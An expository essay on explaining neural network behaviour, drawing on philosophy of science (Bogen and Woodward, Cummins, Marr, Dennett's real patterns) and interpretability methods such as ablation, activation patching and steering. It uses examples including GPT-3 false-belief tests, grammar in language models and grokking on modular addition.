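# Functional and mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour, and whether unexplained behaviour is real

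## What needs explaining, and the two kinds of explanation

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers choose the network's layout, and an automatic training procedure sets the weights, changing them slightly after each batch of examples so that the outputs improve. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights. Researchers often find a regular behaviour that nobody designed and that nobody can yet trace to anything specific inside the network. Can such a behaviour count as real before someone explains it, and what would the explanation have to contain? Philosophers of science argued about versions of both questions long before language models existed.

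The puzzle is sharper for neural networks than for brains or stars because every part of a network can be inspected. Anyone who has the weights can read them all and record every number the program computes on the way to an answer. They can also repeat a run exactly if they fix the random choices and the order of the arithmetic, since computers that split a sum among many processors may otherwise round it slightly differently each time. Yet none of this explains what the network does. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one could in principle write down a whole language model as a single enormous mathematical function, but that this description alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. Saying that a model "just" multiplies matrices or predicts the next word doesn't explain why some of its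 answers are good and others bad, because it is true of both.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe a behaviour that was eventually explained. CLIP is an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. Researchers found that if they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the picture as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the picture did not help much, since it did not explain why the label affected the classification more than the apple did. Then the researchers found neurons (single computing units) in CLIP that responded both to images and to text, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict, although the model's weights had not changed.

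So "no known mechanism" means that nobody has found an intelligible account, not that a physical cause is missing. Kästner and Crook similarly define a system's opacity as someone's lack of knowledge about the elements of the system that matter for their purposes. A behaviour can therefore be opaque to a user but clear to a developer, or become clear later. Because opacity depends on what people know, it doesn't seem to count against the behaviour being real. But it doesn't show that the behaviour is real either, since people can also fail to find a mechanism for a behaviour that never existed.

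### Data, phenomena and artefacts

*Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) distinguishes data from phenomena, a distinction that talk of "observations" tends to blur. Its plainest example is the melting point of lead. An experimenter takes many thermometer readings, which differ slightly even when the equipment works well, and estimates the melting point from their average. The readings are the data, and they are evidence for the phenomenon, which is the stable regularity that lead melts at about 327 degrees. The melting point need not match any of the readings.

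A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at the temperature it does, but not why a thermometer gave a particular reading, because the reading also depended on the purity of the sample, the position of the sensor and the observer's attention. Bogen and Woodward conclude that scientific theories typically explain phenomena rather than data.

An apparent regularity may be an artefact of the measurement, the sample or the analysis. Bogen and Woodward expect a phenomenon, by contrast, to turn up under a variety of procedures, which may yield quite different data. For example, physicists detected weak neutral currents, a kind of interaction between particles, in about 100 of some 290,000 bubble-chamber photographs at one laboratory, and in the records of electronic detectors at another. If an effect appears in only one specialised body of data, or changes greatly with the details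 of the procedure, there is reason to suspect an artefact.

Bogen and Woodward argue from scientific practice that data can be trusted without a theory of how they came about. Experimenters judge reliability by repeating the measurement, controlling for factors that could mimic the effect, analysing the data statistically and checking that the apparatus reproduces known results. They can do most of this without explaining the data in any detail. A neural network's behaviour can therefore be accepted or rejected as a phenomenon before anyone has looked inside the network. There is a further question about what sort of thing a phenomenon is, and Apel (2011) rejects the common reading that phenomena are simply patterns in data sets. When a pattern deserves to be called real is also disputed.

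One example from language models is the argument over whether GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. Millière and Buckner recount that in 2023 Michal Kosinski gave the model false-belief tasks from developmental psychology, in which the right answer depends on noticing that a character believes something untrue. It did about as well as nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then changed the tasks slightly. They still required inferring a false belief, but the model's performance dropped significantly.

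The individual answers here are data. That GPT-3 did well on the classic versions may be a perfectly good phenomenon, if a narrow one. What Ullman's variations undermined was the step from there to a general capacity, and the appearance of that capacity looks like an artefact of the wording, perhaps because the classic tasks were in the training text. (All of this concerns an old model and settles nothing about current ones.)

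Millière and Buckner add that success on the altered tasks would not have settled the matter either. Tests of this kind support conclusions about people because psychologists can make plausible assumptions about how people arrive at their answers, and those assumptions may fail for a language model. This argument seems right about the claim that a model answers by representing what other people believe. That claim concerns how the answers come about, so more test scores will not be enough to establish it. Behavioural tests can still establish by themselves that a model reliably answers a certain range of questions correctly.

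### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Most current models are transformers, in which each position in the text has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it to the stream. The model then uses the vector at the last position to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

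Attention heads move information between positions, and a layer usually has several heads. For a given position, a head assigns a share to that position and to each earlier one, with the shares adding up to one. It then averages information from those positions, weighted by the shares, and adds the result to the stream at the given position. The rest of the layer processes each position separately.

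Training begins with random weights. The procedure compares the model's predictions with the token that came next, computes an error score, called the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully.

### What "function" can mean

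The claim that an attention head is *for* something could mean at least three things, and each calls for different evidence.

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) defines the function of a part as what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. The heart's function in the circulatory system is to pump, because its ability to pump helps explain how that system transports material around the body. Functions in this sense are always relative to a capacity that somebody wants to explain. The heart's thumping contributes nothing to transport, but it would have a function in an account of how doctors detect a faulty valve.

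Larry Wright in the 1970s and Ruth Millikan in the 1980s tied function to history instead. On this view, the heart's function is to pump because hearts exist now as a result of past hearts pumping. This accounts for malfunction, since a heart that cannot pump still has that function and is failing to perform it. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* sets out Cummins's objection to any such use of function, namely that what a heart does cannot explain why it is there, because it has to be there before it can do anything. The usual reply is that the pumping of *earlier* hearts explains why the present one is there.

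Training is the obvious analogue of selection in a network. A head's weights have their present values partly because earlier versions of them lowered the loss. The analogy is loose because natural selection works on a population of rival variants that reproduce, while training usually adjusts one set of weights all at once. Some of the resulting structure may be a by-product, or a remnant of the random starting values, with no selected function.

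The neuroscientist David Marr gave a different answer in his book *Vision* (1982), which distinguished three levels of understanding an information-processing system. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why that is the appropriate problem. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementational level covers what physically carries out those steps. Marr's example is a cash register, which adds because addition gives a shop's bill the properties we want. The total doesn't depend on the order in which the goods reach the till, and buying nothing costs nothing. We can know this without knowing whether the machine works in decimal or binary, or whether it has gears inside.

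One common type of attention head attends from each token to the token just before it. Suppose that in a finished chatbot such a head helps the model recognise names it receives in two pieces, such as "Pots" and "dam", and that without the head the chatbot gets questions about Potsdam wrong. Helping to recognise the name is then the head's causal role in answering those questions. Suppose also that training records show the head forming very early, before the model could answer questions about any city, when it helped to predict stock phrases (after "order", the token "to" is a much better guess if the token before was "in"). Then training selected the head for predicting phrases. At Marr's computational level, the problem is to predict the next token of human writing, and nearby words help because the words in a sentence depend on one another. This explanation does not mention the head,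 and it would apply equally to a network without attention heads.

These descriptions are compatible, and one can change without the other. If fine-tuning altered the later layers so that they no longer used the head's output, the head would lose its causal role, but its history would be the same. Removing the head from the finished model provides evidence about its causal role there, but at best indirect evidence about what training favoured. Studying that calls for copies of the model saved during training. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* allows for such differences by including temporal scope among its four axes for classifying explanations in the field.

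### Mechanisms, and how researchers look for them

A functional explanation, in any of these senses, can leave open how a system does what it does, whereas a mechanistic explanation has to specify this. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up condition to a finishing condition. On this account, explaining a phenomenon means describing how the mechanism produces it.

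One example of a mechanistic explanation is the account of how a channel lets sodium into a nerve cell. A spreading change in voltage repels a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped section of the channel protein. This section rotates and opens a pore. Hairpin-shaped sections of the protein then move into the pore, and their pattern of charges makes it selective for sodium. Sodium ions flow into the cell and raise its internal voltage. Each step makes the next one understandable. If nobody can say what happens between two steps, the explanation has a gap. An account with such gaps is called a mechanism sketch, and philosophers disagree about how much a sketch explains.

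Machamer and colleagues limit the demand for no gaps by allowing each field to stop at parts that it treats as unproblematic, which is why molecular biologists rarely go down to quantum physics. They define a function as the role that an entity or activity plays in a mechanism, which is close to Cummins's sense. A functional account of a part can therefore be a step towards a mechanistic explanation. But a functional account does not settle which mechanism is at work, because different mechanisms can produce the same function (philosophers call this multiple realisation).

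Machamer and colleagues confined their claims to neurobiology and molecular biology. Kästner and Crook apply the approach to trained networks, as do Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. In a language model, the set-up would be a prompt and the finish would be a set of probabilities for the next token. It is less clear what the entities are. Candidates include single neurons, attention heads, features (directions in the model's internal state that researchers take to stand for something) and circuits (subsets of components that together carry out some computation). Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide up a network. They think the better division is the one that helps more with understanding, prediction and control in the case at hand, as with organs, cells and molecules in biology.

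Williams and colleagues also object to setting mechanistic work against "merely" behavioural work. The search for a mechanism typically starts with identifying and characterising a phenomenon, because researchers need to know what the network does, and under what conditions, before they can explain it. Behavioural evidence is also useful later. Two algorithms that agree on ordinary inputs may fail on different unusual ones, so a careful map of the network's failures can rule one of them out. If they are right, it is normal for research to have a well-described behaviour without a mechanism, and the missing mechanism doesn't count against the behaviour.

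Most of the remaining work consists of interventions, which are deliberate changes to one part of the system to see what else changes. Reading information off a network is not enough to show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare it to throwing block letters into a pond, where the right apparatus might recover the word from the ripples even though the word plays no role in how the pond behaves. On the view of causation they adopt, one thing directly causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed.

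Three interventions are common in language models:

- **Ablation** removes or neutralises a component, for instance by replacing a head's output with zeros or with its average over many texts. If the behaviour disappears, the component probably mattered. If it survives, another component may have compensated.
- **Activation patching** copies an internal value from one run into another. A researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", and put a value from the first run into the second. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the value at that point carries something that distinguishes the two prompts.
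- **Steering** adds a vector to the residual stream to push the output towards a concept or trait. Researchers often obtain the vector by averaging the model's internal states over texts that show the trait, doing the same for texts that don't, and subtracting. Success shows that the added vector *can* bring about the behaviour, which is weaker than showing that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour in that way.

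In each case the researcher judges the result by the model's outputs. A score that was already an artefact will mislead here too, because an ablation can lower it without affecting the capacity it was supposed to measure.

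## When a pattern counts as real: gliders, noisy bars and unknown causes

People predict one another's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires. If you throw a brick at someone who is looking your way, you can expect them to duck even if you know nothing about their nerves. Yet nobody has found a belief in a brain, and some philosophers have concluded that there are no beliefs. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defended the intermediate position that beliefs are real in the way that a pattern in data is real. Because beliefs are contentious, he began with two examples in which everyone can see exactly what is happening. Other philosophers have since applied the idea to much of science, and it suits a neural network whose behaviour is regular but whose workings are obscure.

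### Gliders

The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, runs on a grid of square cells, each of which is either on or off. At each time step, the same rule updates every cell according to how many of its eight neighbours (including the diagonal ones) are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step. Otherwise, it is off. Nothing else affects the grid, so anyone who knows its present state can work out every later one.

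One arrangement of five live cells has the name "glider". Starting from the shape on the left, the rule produces this sequence (a # marks a live cell):

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
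```

At step 0, the live cell in the top row has only one live neighbour, so it turns off. The empty cell at the left of the second row touches three live cells, so it turns on. After four steps, the original shape reappears one cell down and one cell to the right.

Because the rule is the same everywhere, the glider repeats the first four steps from each new position for as long as the surrounding grid stays empty. After 400 steps it has completed 100 cycles, so it is 100 cells down and 100 cells right of where it started. Computing the same answer cell by cell on a 200 by 200 grid would mean updating 40,000 cells 400 times, or 16 million applications of the rule.

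The rule covers only individual cells, which switch on and off but never move. After eight steps, a glider occupies none of the cells it started with. The case for calling a glider real is that someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict the grid with much less work than someone who thinks only in terms of cells, though the predictions are less reliable. Stray live cells can break a glider up, and another pattern, the "eater", destroys a glider in four steps and then returns to its original shape. Generalisations about gliders therefore need a qualifier such as "usually" or "if nothing gets in the way", unlike the rule for cells.

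Dennett extends the example to a universal computer, which could in principle be built in Life with streams of gliders as its tape, and which could play chess. William Poundstone, who wrote a book on Life, estimated that a self-reproducing machine of this kind would take about ten trillion cells. Someone watching the cells would probably see nothing of interest, but if they guessed that the computer was playing chess, they could predict the next stream of gliders by working out White's best move. The prediction might fail, since the program might play badly, but the alternative is to follow trillions of cells through many thousands of steps.

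### What noisy bars cost to describe

A glider on an empty grid follows its pattern without exception, but most regularities in science and in the behaviour of language models have exceptions. To illustrate such imperfect patterns, Dennett printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program filled each row with alternating groups of ten black and ten white dots, making five black bars, and random noise then flipped between 1 per cent of the dots in the cleanest frame and 50 per cent in the worst. The bars are still visible in the two frames with 25 per cent noise, which have different dots flipped. At 50 per cent the frame looks like static.

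His test is whether any description shorter than the "bit map" reproduces the frame exactly. The bit map lists each dot as black or white, which takes 900 bits. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, in which a string of symbols is random if it has no description shorter than itself. One candidate for a shorter description is "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for the following dots", followed by a list of the exceptions. Its length is the small, fixed number of bits needed to describe the bars, plus the number needed for the list.

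A crude list gives the number of each flipped dot. Numbers up to 900 take ten bits each, so the nine exceptions in the 1 per cent frame cost 90 bits. But at 10 per cent there are 90 exceptions, which cost 900 bits, and the whole gain has gone although anyone can see the bars. A better method is to agree on an order for all the possible ways of choosing 90 dots out of 900, and then to send only the position of the right choice in that order. This brings the cost down to about

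900 × H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

and q is the noise rate. H is the binary entropy, a measure of how uncertain a yes-or-no matter is. It is 0 if the answer is always the same, and 1 if both answers are equally likely. For q = 0.25 the formula gives 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415, or about 0.811, and 900 times that is 730.

| Dots flipped | Bits for the exceptions | Saving on the bit map |
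|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

The description of the bars must be subtracted from the saving, so at 50 per cent noise the "compressed" version is slightly longer than the bit map. The same program made this frame and the others, so we know a bar-making process was at work, but the frame contains no bars. Dennett would rather say this than talk of a pattern that nobody could ever discern. Knowing the mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for there to be a pattern.

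The amount of data also matters. Suppose that describing the bars takes 50 bits and that the noise rate is 40 per cent. In a 900-dot frame, listing the exceptions takes about 26 bits fewer than the bit map, so mentioning the bars makes the total description longer. In a frame ten times as large, it takes about 261 bits fewer, which is several times the 50 bits needed to describe the bars. A faint regularity can therefore fail the test in a small sample and pass it in a large one without any change in its source. A regularity in a language model's behaviour may fail for this reason when someone has tried only a few dozen prompts.

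Calling a frame "D" and sending that single letter does not count as compression. A general system would need a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, and there are so many of these that the names would be as long as the bit maps. If a description is short only because the receiver already holds an enormous codebook, the size of the codebook has to be counted too.

Dennett counts a pattern as real if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If the same 900 bits came as a row of hexadecimal digits (base 16), hardly anyone would suspect bars, but the bars would be there. No general procedure can find the shortest description of every string. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, uses a simpler measure, the length of a model plus the length of its errors. His example is the string 0110111001101110,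 where each error counts as one bit. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits and makes 10 errors, for a total of 12. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and makes 2 errors, for a total of 10. Copying out the string takes 16 bits. The second model has the lowest total of these three, but the string is exactly "01101110" repeated twice, which takes 8 bits and makes no errors. So producing a short description shows that a pattern exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that there is none.

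Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines one gambler who bets on the simple bars and allows for a high error rate, and another who finds some order in the "noise" and uses a more complicated rule that makes fewer errors. Both make money, and Dennett sees no need to say that only one of their patterns is real, since the better choice depends on how much mistakes cost and how much effort the gambler can spare. Astrology also has an elaborate system of patterns, but he points out that the people who got rich from them did so by selling them rather than betting on them.

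### Whether a pattern needs a hidden original

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are formulas in a "language of thought", physically present in the brain. As Dennett describes his view, we could learn nothing about reality from the pattern we see in people's behaviour unless a process inside them held that pattern in pure form before slips, distractions and errors of observation blurred it. The bar frames fit this picture because the program generates flawless bars and then adds the noise.

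Dennett answered by making bars in another way. This time the program scattered black dots thickly around five positions along each row and more thinly in between, which gave soft grey bands without edges. It then repeatedly picked three vertically adjacent dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars gradually appeared, although the program never contained perfect bars for noise to spoil. A careful observer could tell the difference, because the new edges sometimes fall a dot or so away from where the old program nearly always put them, but "ten black, ten white" is still a good short description of the new bars.

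He thinks that selection and learning often produce order of this sort. The shape of a bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics, although those principles aren't written down anywhere in the bird. People could likewise come to roughly follow a good rule in their reasoning, even if that rule isn't written anywhere in the brain. Training could produce the same kind of order in a neural network.

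Dennett seems to be right about what exists. The second set of frames has no hidden original, yet it would be odd to deny that it has bars. But Fodor's question about the source still matters, because the two programs respond differently to interventions. Removing the noise from the original program gives perfect bars, while removing the voting from the other gives a grey blur. Dennett says it can be rational to ignore such differences. That is true for someone who only wants to predict more frames from the same source, but anyone who plans to change the source needs to know which program it is.

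Dennett argues that a pattern can be a cause even if it has no inner counterpart. His example is a sign in a restaurant window that reads "Free Lunch", which will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. We can predict its effect from what passers-by can understand it to mean, and changes in its colour or lettering matter much less. We can test this by varying the sign, and he thinks any pattern that supports such tests is a causal one.

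### Stricter tests, and a looser one

Compression is a fairly easy test to pass, and several philosophers have wanted a stricter one. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Tyler Millhouse accepts that data are compressible if and only if they contain a pattern, but disputes Dennett's further step of treating high-level models as compressed versions of a system's detailed behaviour. Millhouse thinks this step fits badly with how data scientists work.

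A model can also predict a system's outputs correctly and be wrong about how the system works inside. For example, someone might claim that a machine sorts lists of names by repeatedly swapping neighbouring names that are in the wrong order. The claim predicts every output perfectly, but so would a claim about any other correct sorting method, and the outputs are equally compressible whichever method the machine uses. Millhouse has proposed a criterion that applies to the interpretation itself, namely the length of the program needed to translate the machine's physical states faithfully into the states that the model posits. By this criterion, the machine really does instantiate the pattern if a short program is enough. If the translation needs a huge table with a separate entry for every case, most of the pattern is in the table, much as it was in the codebook of names for frames.

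Dennett could fairly reply that he can apply his own test to a record of the machine's internal states instead of its outputs, and such records are easy to collect from a neural network. He could add that he never took beliefs to be parts of the brain. Millhouse's criterion looks right for the claim that a machine sorts by swapping neighbours, but it would be too strict for the simpler claim that the machine sorts.

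In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez propose counting a pattern as real only if ignoring it would leave the description of the data incomplete. This is meant to exclude redundant patterns. In a clean frame, for example, the bars alternate every ten dots, and the first ten dots of each row are black. Both facts shorten the description, but the second is unnecessary once we have the first. James Ladyman and Don Ross had suggested the same principle in 2007, but Suñé and Martínez argue that Ladyman and Ross's definition still lets in redundant patterns.

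Their tool is conditional Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string S, written K(S), is the length of the shortest program that outputs S. The conditional version, K(S|T), is the length of the shortest program that outputs S when given another string, T, as input. The difference K(S) − K(S|T) measures how much information T provides about S. If S is a recording of a conversation and T is a library of statistics about speech, K(S|T) will often be smaller than K(S). For the noisy frames, the shortest program that already has the bars as input gets no shorter when it is also given the fact about the first ten dots. It does get shorter when it is given the order that the second gambler found in the noise, so that pattern counts as real alongside the bars.

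Suñé and Martínez also argue that patterns can be partial and untidy. Biologists study "CpG islands", stretches of DNA in which the base C is unusually often followed by G, although knowing where the islands are is far from enough to reconstruct a genome. In the worm *C. elegans*, short runs of the bases A and T recur roughly every ten bases in regions that make up about a tenth of the genome. These runs seem to help inserted genes stay active in the cells that produce eggs and sperm. The ten-base spacing is probably partly accidental, and a method that separated the data into meaning and noise might discard it, but geneticists are interested in the runs, including their accidental features.

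By contrast, McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that if any pattern is real, all of them are. He points out that one can subtract any pattern from a set of measurements of the same length and call the remainder "noise". The data then equal the pattern plus the noise, and there are infinitely many ways to split them like this. Calling only some of these patterns real requires an objective difference that shows up in the data, and McAllister thinks that neither compression nor prediction provides one.

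He objects to compression because it depends on whatever else was going on when someone collected the data. One could make a bogus pattern give the shorter description by changing the other causes while leaving the cause of a pattern as it was. He thinks a successful prediction only means that the noise around the pattern was no greater in the new data than in the old, and that any limit on acceptable noise would be arbitrary. He concludes that since the world caused all of the data, something in the world must have caused every component of them, however we picked it out.

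Someone might object that nearly all of these patterns have no known cause. McAllister replies that we should expect this from an incomplete science with limited interests, and that the pattern itself is the evidence for its cause. He also points out that scientists keep finding information in what their predecessors dismissed. Astronomers studying the spectra of stars treated the lines left by ozone in the Earth's atmosphere as noise. Elizabeth Griffin later went back to the old records and used those lines to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

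The ozone case is convincing, but the ozone lines were a recurring pattern that would have passed Dennett's test all along, and the general conclusion doesn't follow from them. A total can have a cause without every arithmetical component of it having one. For example, a café bill of £12 is also £1,000 minus £988, and although the customers caused the whole bill, nobody ordered anything for £1,000. The limit on noise doesn't have to be arbitrary either. Dennett's gamblers have to do better than chance on data they haven't seen, and the level of chance isn't set by convention. If a proposed pattern of black and white dots is wrong half the time, it predicts no better than a coin toss and saves no bits.

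McAllister also objects to the principle that redundant patterns aren't real. He thinks Ladyman and Ross's version allows at most one real pattern per data set, and that the only reason for this limit is convenience. His own example suggests that a test based on what each pattern adds could avoid the limit. The Earth's rotation makes the sea surface about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles. Uneven masses inside the Earth make it some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, and tides, currents and winds add smaller differences. Each of these patterns helps to describe the measurements even when the others are given, so all of them could count as real.

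McAllister is still right that compression cannot by itself identify the cause of a pattern. A scratch on a camera lens leaves a line on every photograph. The line is a real pattern in the photographs, and we can use it to predict the next photograph, but it is an artefact if someone takes it for a feature of the landscape. Bogen and Woodward's advice to vary the procedure therefore still applies to a pattern that has passed Dennett's test. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman similarly requires that real things be detectable in more than one way, which he calls triangulation. The last doubters accepted atoms when very different methods agreed on Avogadro's number, which fixes how many atoms there are in a given amount of a substance. He adds that gliders are a misleading model here because they can be detected only on the grid itself, whereas temperature has effects in many different settings.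 For a language model, triangulation would include rewording the tasks, as Ullman did with GPT-3's false-belief tests.

### "No known mechanism, so no phenomenon"

None of this requires knowing how a pattern arises before accepting that it is real. But scientists do distrust effects they cannot explain, and it isn't obvious that they are wrong to.

The rejection of continental drift is the usual warning against dismissing a pattern because its cause is unknown. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart, citing the fit between coastlines and the matching rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Many geologists rejected the idea, partly because nobody could explain what would push a continent through the solid ocean floor. The forces Wegener suggested were far too weak, as the geophysicist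 Harold Jeffreys pointed out, but the continents had moved. Opinion changed in the 1960s, and Ladyman credits data about magnetism on the ocean floor. The rocks on either side of the mid-ocean ridges had preserved reversals of the Earth's magnetic field in matching stripes, as one would expect if new floor formed at the ridges and spread outwards.

That discovery supplied part of a mechanism, since it meant that continents travel with the moving sea floor and don't have to plough through it. But geologists accepted that the plates move while they were still arguing about what drives them.

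General anaesthesia was accepted much more readily. In 1846 the dentist William Morton publicly demonstrated in Boston that a patient who had inhaled ether could undergo an operation without apparent pain. Surgeons in Europe were using ether within months. Nobody knew how it worked, and for decades the best clue was a correlation, discovered around 1900, between an anaesthetic's strength and how readily it dissolves in oil. Researchers have since identified proteins in nerve cells on which various anaesthetics act, but how this leads to unconsciousness is still not fully understood. This gap was never a good reason to doubt that ether worked, because the effect was large, came on within minutes, depended on the dose, wore off, and could be repeated by other surgeons.

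Continental drift and anaesthesia both lacked a known mechanism, so that cannot be why only drift met resistance. One difference is that surgeons could watch ether work, while Wegener's evidence was indirect and rival theories could account for much of it (land bridges that later sank would explain the fossils). Another is that what geologists knew about rock seemed to rule out drift, while nothing doctors knew about nerves in 1846 ruled out ether.

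"No known mechanism" can thus mean only that we don't know how the behaviour is produced, or it can mean that the behaviour conflicts with things we have good reason to believe. Only the second is much of an objection. Such conflicts do come up with language models. Suppose a chatbot seems to remember what a user told it last week. If its weights haven't changed since then and its developer keeps no record of conversations, nothing could have carried the information, so it makes sense to look for an artefact. The chatbot may have made a lucky guess, or the user may have given the fact away again in the new prompt.

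We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a doubt of this kind should count. The odds on a claim after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an experiment would come out positive 80 per cent of the time if an effect is real, and 4 per cent of the time, through chance or some artefact, if it isn't. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 20.

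A doubter who cannot see how the effect could arise might start by giving it a probability of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. The result multiplies those odds by 20, which makes them 20 to 19, or a probability of about 0.51. Someone without that worry might start at 0.5, or even odds, and end up at 20 to 1, or about 0.95. The same experiment leaves the doubter undecided and the other person nearly convinced, and neither has made a mistake. If a second experiment of the same strength is also positive, the doubter moves to odds of 400 to 19 and reaches about 0.95 too. In this example, then, the doubter needs one extra experiment because the mechanism is missing. The experiments have to be independent, since two tests that share a flaw in their wording don't justify multiplying by 20 twice. The argument "no known mechanism, so no phenomenon" works only for someone who starts at a probability of zero,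 and no experiment could change that person's mind.

A failed search for a mechanism can also be evidence that an effect isn't real, and a better search gives stronger evidence. If the effect isn't real, the search will fail, barring a false discovery. If the effect is real but the tools are crude, the search might still fail nine times in ten. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9, which lowers a 0.5 probability that the effect is real only to about 0.47. If the search would find a real mechanism four times in five, the ratio is 0.2, and failure lowers the probability from 0.5 to about 0.17. For complicated behaviours in large language models, present methods are probably closer to the crude end, even with full access to the weights. Anyone who has already lowered their starting probability because the search failed would be counting the failure twice if they also applied the ratio.

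### Grammar in language models

To turn "The dog that can swim has eaten" into a question, English speakers move "has" to the front, not "can", although "can" comes earlier. The correct rule depends on the sentence's grammatical structure, but a network that always moved the first auxiliary verb would still get simple sentences right. So when a language model forms questions well, we can reasonably ask whether that structure is really present in the model.

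In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) use Dennett's idea of real patterns. They argue that linguistic theory describes such patterns in both people and language models. On this view, a grammatical theory can be valid even when nobody knows how it relates to the underlying mechanism, and it needn't correspond to a dedicated circuit in a brain or a network.

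*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) is Futrell and Mahowald's reply to the comments by other researchers published with their article. It includes evidence on the question rule. McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that recurrent networks, an older design, learned a rule based on word order when trained to form questions. Ahuja and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models learned the rule based on structure when trained on the same data with a different objective. Futrell and Mahowald concede that language models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do. In Dennett's terms this is noise, and the structural rule is still a short description that fits most of the answers and keeps working for new sentences. The case for grammar as a real pattern in such models' behaviour therefore looks good.

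Nefdt and Ladyman, in *The language of real patterns*, have doubts about the comparison. As Futrell and Mahowald report the objection, the Game of Life has a simple rule that produces complicated patterns, whereas here a tidy theory describes a messy underlying system. Futrell and Mahowald reply that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. Most people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese, though few have ever had the thought, so this belief is unlikely to be a separate item in the head. The belief still predicts what they will say if asked. This seems a sufficient answer, since Dennett meant the Game of Life only as a step towards beliefs, and his second set of bars already had a tidy description and a messy source.

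In a separate paper, *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt argue that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of language, in so far as they capture its modal structure. Roughly, this means that a good model has to reflect what people could and couldn't say as well as what they have said. By that standard, a pattern in the sentences a language model has already produced would also have to hold for sentences that nobody has tried.

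Millière (2026) also commented on the article. According to Futrell and Mahowald, he is sympathetic to the real-patterns view but thinks they may understate what mechanistic work could reveal about exactly how a model solves a linguistic task. He hopes this work will show which algorithms these systems learn. Futrell and Mahowald share that hope, and point to interventions by Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald that revealed shared structure across related constructions, including questions such as "What did she buy?", where "what" stands in for the missing object of "buy".

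But they expect the answers to be less clean than Millière does. Networks spread their computations over many components, and an overly flexible interpretation method can find structure that isn't there, which is the same problem as Millhouse's giant table. They say that anyone who insists on a circuit that implements a grammatical rule exactly won't find one in a large network or in a brain.

They are probably right that this would be too much to ask before calling grammar real. But Millière's question is no less important, because we can't answer it with Dennett's test. Two models could follow the same grammatical rule equally well but compute it in different ways.

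## Modular addition: one function computed by different mechanisms

Large language models are too big for anyone to fully trace how one applies a grammatical rule. Researchers have come much closer with small networks trained on modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. With p = 12, this is clock arithmetic, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The correct answer is always known, and the networks are small enough to analyse in detail. Several groups have done so, and they disagree about whether the networks all add in the same way.

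Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo p = 113. It had four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input was the two numbers and an equals sign, and its output was a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Every number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 7 comes after 6. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing.

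### Grokking

The network soon got all the training pairs right, but it did badly on unseen pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. Many people would have stopped training before then, concluding that the network had memorised the answers. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed improvement in 2022 and called it grokking. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), it was discovered because a researcher went on holiday and left a model training.

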